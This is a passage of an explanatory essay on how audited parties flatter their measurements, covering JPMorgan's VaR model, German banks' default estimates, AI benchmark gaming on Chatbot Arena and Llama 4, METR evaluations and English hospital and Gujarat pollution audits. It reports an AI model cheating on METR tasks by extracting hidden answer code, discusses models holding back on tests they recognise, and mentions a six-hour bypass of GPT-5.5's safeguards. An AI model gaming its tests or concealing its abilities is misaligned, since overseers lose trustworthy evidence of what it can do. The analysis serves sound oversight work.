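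The proactive rate is still used despite criticism. In a report on hate speech under the European Union's Digital Services Act, TikTok said it took down 96.3% of the content it removed before any user had reported it, according to Social Media Today. Meta's European reports are hard to use for a different reason. According to INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, they combine hate speech with other violations in a single "illegal content" category, so readers can't isolate the hate speech figures.

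### JPMorgan's new risk model

Anyone who reads Facebook's definitions carefully can see the denominator, but the workings of a statistical model are much harder to see. Banks rely on such models because nobody can observe a risk directly. One common estimate is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a set of investments should stay within on, say, 95% of ordinary trading days. Banks set limits on VaR and report it to regulators and investors.

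At the start of 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, was buying huge amounts of credit derivatives, which are in effect bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how these trades pushed value-at-risk (VaR) over both the office's own limit and the bankwide limit of $125 million, which managers temporarily raised to $140 million. In late January, while still in breach, the office hurriedly adopted a new VaR model, which its analysts had built because they thought the old one overstated risk. The new model cut the portfolio's VaR by 50%, which ended the breach. The office then bought more, and the portfolio's face value rose from $51 billion in January to $157 billion in March.

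In April the bank told investors that the office's VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, only $3 million more than in the previous quarter. It didn't mention that the model had changed. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The original comparison can therefore be split into two parts, in millions of dollars:

67 − 64 = (129 − 64) + (67 − 129) = 65 − 62 = 3

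Risk had doubled when measured the same way in both quarters. The new model removed almost all of that increase from the reported figure, so an investor who compared the two quarters would have thought that little had changed.

At least part of the drop came from a mistake. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that a spreadsheet in the new model divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the modeler had intended. If a rate moves from 1.0% to 1.2%, the 0.2-point change is about 18% of the average (1.1%) but only 9% of the sum (2.2%), so markets looked half as volatile as they were. An error like this isn't laundering, but people adopting a model to end a breach have little reason to ask why its results are so low. Demos, an advocacy group, says the best practice is to run a new model beside the old one for several months and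 look for anomalies.

The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. A letter to bank regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2013) mentions single-day losses of $415 million and $570 million. Both are more than three times the $129 million VaR under the old model, so even a correct VaR wouldn't have prepared anyone for them. A 95% VaR is the amount that losses should exceed on about one day in 20, and it doesn't limit how large those losses can be. VaR therefore already had a specification gap, and the model change added a measurement gap.

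Another of the bank's models did produce a warning. It estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets, with 99% confidence, and at the end of February its estimate for the office was $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers "look like garbage". The letter treats the closeness of $6.3 billion to the eventual loss as evidence that the model was accurate. The match is probably partly luck, because a worst-case estimate isn't a forecast of the actual loss. But the estimate had risen by more than 300% in under seven weeks, which should have worried people even if they didn't trust its exact size.

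The head of the London office wrote instead, "We need to win on the methodology." Regulators let banks apply this model to some positions and a different formula to others, depending on the nature of the trades, so regrouping a trade could change the capital requirement without changing what the bank owned. The office's chief quantitative analyst proposed assigning each position to whichever group would give the lowest capital requirement for the bank as a whole. He argued that the rules were full of arbitrary factors and overstated the real risk. Two colleagues phoned to warn him against discussing this in emails. The bank eventually let him choose the initial grouping, provided that each trade then stayed in its group.

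The bank sent its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, routine notices about the new VaR model in January, and its reports showed the breaches as they happened. It should have obtained the agency's approval for the model but didn't. The Senate investigators found no sign that anyone at the agency asked how the bank could halve its risk overnight.

### What German banks told the regulator

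JPMorgan is one case, and investigators looked at it because it went so badly. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the problem across many banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. The Basel II capital rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, let a bank use its own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default, once the supervisor had approved its models. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital against the loan.

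Banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others whose requirement didn't. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could compare the two groups within a bank over the same period. That comparison matters because the financial crisis began soon after the new rules took effect and would have made almost any estimate from 2007 look too optimistic.

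In the working-paper version, the default rates that banks estimated for loans under the new approach were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. A bank that had lent to 1,000 firms and estimated a 2% chance of default for each would expect 20 defaults and get 25 to 30. Loans made under the new approach also defaulted more often than those under the old one, although they required less capital.

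Honest modeling errors could explain much of that, but they don't explain the interest rates as well. Banks charged more for the loans made under the new approach, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they reported to the regulator. Interest rates also depend on other things, including competition and collateral, so this evidence is not conclusive. The version published in 2022 adds that underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

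The Senate committee's letter asks regulators to reconsider letting banks use one set of VaR models for regulation and another for managing risk or informing investors. It also recommends standardized models, with less freedom for each bank to design its own. However, a common model will fit some banks badly, and any mistake in it will affect every bank at once.

### What AI benchmarks are supposed to measure

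A default is a definite event, so researchers could eventually compare the banks' estimates with what happened. Many properties that people want to check in AI models have no such outcome. *Measuring what Matters*, the benchmark review cited earlier for its sampling figures, also examined whether benchmarks define what they are testing.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read them and kept 445. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, what task it used, how it scored the answers and what its creators claimed based on the results.

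Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they were measuring. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the property, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks (78.2% × 52.2%) came with a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

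These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only slightly more than halfway between chance and perfect, and reviewers might differ on whether a definition is "contested". The review shows that a developer who wants to claim that a model is harmless can choose among tests built on different ideas of harm, but it doesn't show that anyone took advantage of this vagueness.

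The scoring formula leaves more room for choice. Exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the expected one, was used to score at least some answers in 81.3% of benchmarks. About a fifth required answers in a particular format. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 math problems but puts 15 of its correct answers in the wrong format. A program that enforces the format will give it 75, and one that accepts any format will give it 90. The strict score is appropriate if other software has to read the answers, and the tolerant score is appropriate if the aim is to measure mathematical ability. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers often can't tell whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce.

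Such choices are starting to have legal consequences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks will inform the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Their review covers about 110 publications that criticize benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

### Safety scores that track general ability

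*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks measure anything separate from a model's general ability. It combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, for dozens of language models, and then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

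Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. More capable models did worse on some other benchmarks, such as tests of dangerous knowledge, because a model that knows more biology usually knows more of the hazardous parts too. Ren and colleagues inferred that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and recommended designing safety benchmarks that don't simply follow capability.

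One of their comparisons shows how much the formula matters. A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as it expects to be. The Brier score, a common way of grading stated confidence, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose model A is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is

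0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Model B is always 99% confident and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident by 9 points, but its Brier score is

0.9 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.99)² ≈ 0.098

The overconfident model, B, has a much better Brier score because the score also depends on accuracy. A formula that measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy gives A an error of zero and B an error of 9 points. *Safetywashing* found that the Brier score was closely correlated with capability and that the narrower measure of calibration was not. A developer with a capable but overconfident model could report the Brier score as a measure of calibration and not be obviously wrong.

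A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. If the invented assistant learns more medicine and gives fewer dangerous answers as a result, its users are safer. But the correlation undermines the claim that the developer has done something for safety beyond making a better model. A correlation of 0.8 still leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained, so some models will be notably safer or less safe than their capability suggests.

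These results cover models from 2024 and earlier. Eriksson and colleagues cited them a year later as a reason to worry about safety benchmarks, but they were reviewing other people's criticisms and didn't repeat the calculation. Correlations like these can change when new models are trained differently or when nearly every model scores close to the maximum.

### Telling a legitimate choice from laundering

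Every measurement needs a formula, and some formula will always give the most flattering result, so a party's use of a favorable one proves very little. A reviewer can learn more from when the party chose the formula, whether it kept to it, and what else it published with the result.

A party that declares its method before seeing any results can't fit the method to them. In the example at the start of this section, a developer could reasonably include refusals in the denominator or leave them out. Once the auditor knows that one choice gives 2.4% and the other 3.0%, nobody should trust the developer to choose. JPMorgan changed its VaR model when it was already over the limit, and its analyst grouped trades by looking at what each grouping would cost. For benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the property, including what it excludes and whether it has separate parts.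 A developer that publishes such a definition before testing for harmlessness will find it harder to change the word's meaning later.

Applying the method consistently means using it for every period, product and audience. There have to be exceptions because methods improve, and Facebook was right to start reporting prevalence. A party that changes its method can still publish the new figure under both methods or recalculate the old figures. If JPMorgan had published $129 million next to $67 million in April, investors would have seen the effect of the change immediately. The German banks probably fail this test as well, if they priced loans on one view of the risk and reported another. A consistent formula isn't enough when the party controls its inputs. Facebook's definition of the proactive rate stayed the same while the company was reducing the number of complaints.

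Showing the alternative indicators keeps readers from mistaking one figure for another. To its credit, Facebook published prevalence next to its proactive rate from November 2020, but it didn't publish its estimates of how much hate speech it removed. Kissane argues that large platforms must have reasonable estimates of such removals, because they sample and label posts to train their software. Rosen's objection that removals are only part of the company's work justifies printing an explanation beside the removal rate, but not leaving the rate out.

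Publishing more figures has risks. A company with ten indicators can put the best one in the press release, and an overseer who receives all ten may read none of them, as happened with JPMorgan's reports. It helps if the rule lists the alternatives and specifies which one determines whether the company passes. If the audited party picks the alternatives, it can make its preferred method seem cautious by picking ones that look even worse.

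A method can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. Dairies used the nitrogen test for protein openly and consistently for decades before anyone put melamine in milk. When the real outcome eventually becomes known, as with loan defaults, comparing it with the earlier estimates is a better check than any rule about procedure. When it never does, much depends on the declaration, whose value depends on when it was made, because a developer can try five formulas in private and then declare the most flattering one before the official test begins.

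## Choosing which results to report

A developer that can try five formulas in private can also run the whole test several times. Suppose the invented assistant gives dangerous replies 3.8% of the time. A laboratory draws 400 replies at random, doctors grade them correctly, and the assistant passes if 10 or fewer are dangerous, which is the 2.5% ceiling. The assistant should fail, and it does about nine times in ten. So the developer orders ten separate tests and sends the regulator only the best result, in a report where every number is true.

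### The best of ten

If p is the chance of passing one test, the chance of failing k independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them passes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 10%, this is 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty.

When readings follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations better than the true value. One standard deviation here is √(0.038 × 0.962 / 400), or 0.96 percentage points, so the developer can expect its best reading to be about 2.3%. Each further attempt adds less, and the best of fifty is on average only about 2.25 standard deviations better than the true value.

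Larger tests reduce the error from reporting only the best result, but not the error from a skewed sample. If each of the ten tests covered 40,000 replies, the best result would typically make the assistant look only 0.15 points better than it is.

An overseer who knows k can correct for the selection by adding the 1.5 points back to the reported 2.3%, or by demanding a stricter result from each test. To hold the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes to 10%, each attempt must have only about a 1% chance of passing. Better still, she can ask for all ten reports and pool them. The pooled estimate from 4,000 replies has a standard error of 0.3 points, which puts the assistant's 3.8% far above the ceiling.

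These corrections fail if the developer miscounts k, the number of attempts. A test that the developer abandoned after a bad first hundred replies still counts as an attempt.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is an unusually well-documented case of this kind of selection, though no law depends on it. Users of the website ask two anonymous AI models the same question and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes between them.

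Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The site's published records left out models that providers were testing privately, so they collected another 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They identified 27 private models from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories. Providers did not have to publish these models' scores.

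In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match.) The researchers also tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

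The site's operators, who now call themselves Arena, rejected much of this. They said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy published in March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and employs the paper's lead authors, as the paper acknowledges. Arena also objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It calculated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new users vote. It attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped.

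Arena is right that noise could explain a 17-point gap. With margins of error of about 20 points, two copies of the same model will differ by roughly 12 points on average. But a provider that keeps only the higher score benefits from that noise.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree less about the size of this effect than they appear to. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 18 points on the gain. The exact figure is about 14, which is not far from Arena's 11. The much larger gains come from variants that differ in quality. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the voting noise has a standard deviation of 6, about nine-tenths of the winner's expected lead is real and would remain in a new test.

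Arena argues that it is good to help providers find their best model, and this is a fair defense of the part of the gain that comes from finding a better model. Singh and colleagues' complaint is still fair, because a provider that enters only one model gets no such choice. Even a real lead only means that the site's voters prefer the model, and a buyer may need something else.

Retesting the chosen variant removes the bias from selecting a lucky score, even if nobody discloses k, as long as the new votes replace the old ones. If the site pools them, adding 3,000 new votes to the first 3,000 only halves the bias. Arena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including the private ones,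 and to limit how many variants a provider could test at once, for example to three.

### Llama 4

In their first response, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the operators said they publish a score only for the model a provider releases, but that safeguard had already failed with Llama 4.

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduces, reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, scored 1417 on the site. The version of Maverick that people could download was not the one that had earned this score. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site's rules did not expressly forbid customized versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not told users that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

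The operators then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. According to AINews, Meta said that it often tries several variants and had optimized this one for conversation.

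Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when the operators ranked the downloadable Maverick, it came below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A user's post put it in 32nd place. The experimental version's high score may have been accurate for that version, which nobody could download, so more votes on it would not have exposed the problem. The operators changed their rules, and by September 2025 the policy of LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, limited the leaderboard to generally available models.

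In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. These claims come from one interview with someone leaving on bad terms, but they suggest that the selection went beyond Chatbot Arena.

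Picking a different model for each benchmark can produce a set of scores that no single model achieved. If one variant scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in conversation, and another scores 70 and 90, a company can report 90 and 90, although each variant averages only 80.

### Different scores for one model

Headline figures can also vary widely when the tester has published every result and nobody suspects manipulation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates success to task length.

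In June 2026 METR (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR analyzed the results in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
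| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | — |

All three figures come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement, and considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where success was a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains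 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Estimates from real work are much lower than those from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by the companies to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. He calculates that the task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

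The software around a model, known as a harness, can affect its score as much as the scoring rule does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026 with a harness that is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

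ARC Prize, which runs the test, publishes both scores because the first compares models under equal conditions and the second measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Each headline score was also the best of six, one for each level of reasoning effort. Reporting the best score hardly matters with OpenAI's features, where the six scores run from 96.7% to 99.9%, but on the standard harness they run from 17.5% to 62.7%.

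Readers can still be misled if someone compares numbers from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### When a low score is the flattering one

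So far the developer has wanted its model to score high on ability, but in a safety check the developer often wants a low score. Many of these checks test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the model passes if it can't. A model that has the dangerous ability can therefore pass if the tester makes little effort to find it.

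*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how large this effect can be on an ordinary benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way. If the games had tested the ability to break into networks, and a rule had allowed release only below 20%, the model would have passed with the two settings off and failed with them on.

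Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do. It includes trying better prompts, supplying tools, allowing more time, giving the model extra training, and using a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators may do too little of it deliberately, but a short deadline can just as easily be the cause. Either way, the results can understate what the model can do, as they would if the model recognized the test and held back.

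The best-of-k formula applies here too, but in this case reporting the best result is the cautious choice. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a cyberattack and a criminal can try 20 times, the criminal has an 88% chance of at least one success. A report that gives only the 10% figure understates the danger. If the first failure sets off an alarm, though, 10% is the right figure, so the number of attempts should depend on how many a real attacker could make before being stopped.

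Testers can easily miss abilities that a model shows only rarely. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, ten attempts will show no success about 90% of the time. Testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A report of no successes therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts.

Counting cheating as failure gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, the lowest of METR's three figures and the most reassuring in a safety check. This method makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the tasks as set, but a model that can find and exploit a flaw in its test has shown an ability that might itself be dangerous. Instead of relying on this figure, METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, some of which only OpenAI could supply, to judge that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

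Testers can create a best-of-k problem if they try many elicitation set-ups and report only the highest score. METR avoids this by choosing its set-up on a small group of tasks and then measuring the model on a separate, larger group. An overseer can also compare how much effort a company puts into different tests. OpenAI recommends the two settings to its customers and to anyone comparing models, so it would have trouble justifying a test of dangerous abilities that left them out.

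### What developers disclose

Developers' written policies now cover elicitation. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework says that tests should use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate the full capability an attacker could get out of it. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to minimize the risk of under-elicitation. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, which presumably refuses less.

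A policy doesn't show how hard testers tried in a particular test, but system cards sometimes do. OpenAI's January 2025 card for o3-mini, for example, gave the model's success rates on hacking challenges with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI's cards have also described such results as a lower bound on what a model can do. That description is honest, but a lower bound can't show that a model's capability is below a given level.

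The amount of effort matters in the same way when testers try to break a model's safeguards. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a method that got past all of GPT-5.5's protections against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and confirmed this in its own testing, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. If a second team had found nothing, readers would need to know how long it had searched.

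METR warns that its list of time horizons is incomplete, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models missing from it. Its policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. But under its agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. When a developer has a right to block publication, outsiders can't tell how many evaluations were withheld.

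Anthropic allowed METR to study its internal data from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The removal doesn't look like an attempt to flatter the company, because the worrying conclusion stayed in, but outsiders can't check how METR reached it. They at least know that evidence is missing, whereas a developer that orders ten tests and submits one report leaves no visible sign of the other nine.

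## Thresholds, and auditors chosen by the audited

If hundreds of developers each send an overseer only their best report, the overseer may still be able to tell that tests were withheld, because too many of the reported results will be just good enough to pass.

### Why effort gathers near the line

Suppose three assistants each answer a million questions a month under the 2.5% ceiling, and they give dangerous replies 1%, 2.6% and 8% of the time. The developer at 2.6% can pass by cutting its rate by 0.1 points, which spares users 1,000 dangerous replies a month. The developer at 8% can spare them 40,000 by halving its rate, but it still fails. The developer at 1% already passes and gains nothing by improving. The check therefore gives the strongest incentive to the developer just above the ceiling, although the assistant at 8% does far more harm.

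The incentive rewards a flattering measurement as much as real safety work, and a flattering measurement is also easier to get when an assistant is near the threshold. The assistant at 2.6% will usually pass if dangerous replies are 96% as likely as others to enter the sample, a skew that nobody would notice. For the assistant at 8% to usually pass, dangerous replies would have to be only 29% as likely as others to enter the sample.

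### Testing for a pile-up

Bunching is economists' term for a pile-up of readings on the favorable side of a threshold. To test for it, an investigator compares the number of readings near the threshold with the number she would expect if there were no threshold. She can't observe the second number, so she sorts the readings into narrow bins and fits a smooth curve to all but the bins closest to the threshold. She then uses the curve to estimate how many readings the excluded bins would contain.

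Here are invented results for a large group of assistants:

| Reported rate | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3–2.4% | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| 2.4–2.5% | 40 | 85 | +45 |
| 2.5–2.6% | 40 | 8 | −32 |
| 2.6–2.7% | 40 | 26 | −14 |
| 2.7–2.8% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A bin with 40 expected readings typically varies by about 6, so chance can't explain a count of 85. The surplus of 46 on the passing side matches the shortage of 46 on the failing side, which suggests that about 46 assistants ended up on the passing side because of the threshold. The counts don't show whether their developers made them slightly safer or changed only the readings.

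Some causes of bunching have nothing to do with effort or cheating. If graders round to the nearest half point, readings will pile up at 2.5%, but also at 2.0% and 3.0%. The regulator may have put the line where most assistants already were, perhaps because the industry lobbied for a limit it could just meet. Readings from before the rule existed can help detect both of these causes. If developers that fail don't report, there will be too few readings on the failing side but no matching surplus on the passing side. The estimate also depends on the investigator's choices, since a different curve or a wider gap around the line will predict different numbers.

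A smooth distribution doesn't show that the readings were produced honestly, either. The developer that got 2.05% from a skewed sample earlier is well below the ceiling, so its reading wouldn't contribute to bunching there. Bunching appears mainly when people can control their readings closely and have no reason to go further than the threshold requires.

### Waiting times in England

English health services offer some of the clearest examples because they record the times of so many events. From 2001 the government gave hospitals, and soon ambulance services, an annual rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few targets. Managers of zero-star organizations risked losing their jobs.

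Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) showed that the number of responses spiked just before eight minutes and dropped suddenly after it. Traffic and distance would produce a smoother curve. The paper reported that inspectors had found a third of services "correcting" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

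A service could improve its figures without falsifying any recorded times. It had some discretion over which calls it classed as life-threatening, and these made up less than a tenth of emergency calls in some services and more than half in others. It was also unclear when the clock should start. If one service starts it when someone answers the phone and another when the caller has given an address, both can report accurate times that measure different intervals.

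Hospital emergency departments had a target of sending patients home or to a ward within four hours of arrival. In March 2003 the government judged departments on a single week, which they knew about in advance. The British Medical Association reported that some brought in extra staff and canceled planned operations that week. Bevan and Hood also described hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entering the building. Those ambulances couldn't answer other emergencies, so meeting one target may have made it harder to meet the other.

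Much of the improvement was nonetheless real. According to the National Audit Office, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Patients were also more satisfied, although visits had increased. Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) compared waits for planned operations in England with those in Scotland, which had no equivalent system of penalties. Long waits became less common in England relative to Scotland, so a general trend in medicine or health spending is unlikely to explain all of the change.

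In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used the bunching to estimate how the four-hour target affected patients. Departures from emergency departments peaked just before four hours. The researchers estimated how long these patients would have waited without the target and calculated that it shortened the wait by 21 minutes for those it affected. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, and mortality fell by 14%. These figures depend on the estimate of waits without the target, but they suggest that many of the patients who left just before four hours actually got treatment sooner.

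Averages can hide what happens to individual patients. At Stafford Hospital, the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, found in 2009 that doctors had left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who were close to the four-hour waiting target. This did save time, but doctors were treating the wrong patients to meet the target.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Bunching alone doesn't show whether people changed the thing being measured or only the measurement. Finding out requires a second measurement by someone with no stake in the result. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat arranged one.

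Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute must have an annual audit. A private auditor, chosen and paid by the factory, visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test how this arrangement affects the reports. Their two-year experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

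Auditors reported that 7% of the plants that kept the old system were above the limit for particles in chimney gas, which was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, measured the same pollutant at the same place in the same way, and found 59% above the limit.

The auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The engineers found only 19% in that range. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the authorities had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, probably because writing down a narrow pass cost the auditors less than properly measuring a very low reading.

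This is false reporting rather than metric laundering. The plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often didn't take all the required measurements. A number that nobody measured can't be precise or representative. Laundering was also possible in Gujarat, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. A plant could run its filters properly for the day, and an honest auditor would then record a true but unrepresentative figure.

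For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes to the auditors' incentives. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500.

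Each change would have been weaker alone. An auditor who is paid more but never rechecked can still invent the figures. If auditors were rechecked but not randomly assigned, plants would still choose whom to hire, so auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of all pollutant readings as within the limit. The changes reduced false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

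The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

The board's own use of penalties probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found one at more than ten times the limit. In practice, the threshold that mattered to plants was far above the legal limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Almost all of the reduction came from them.

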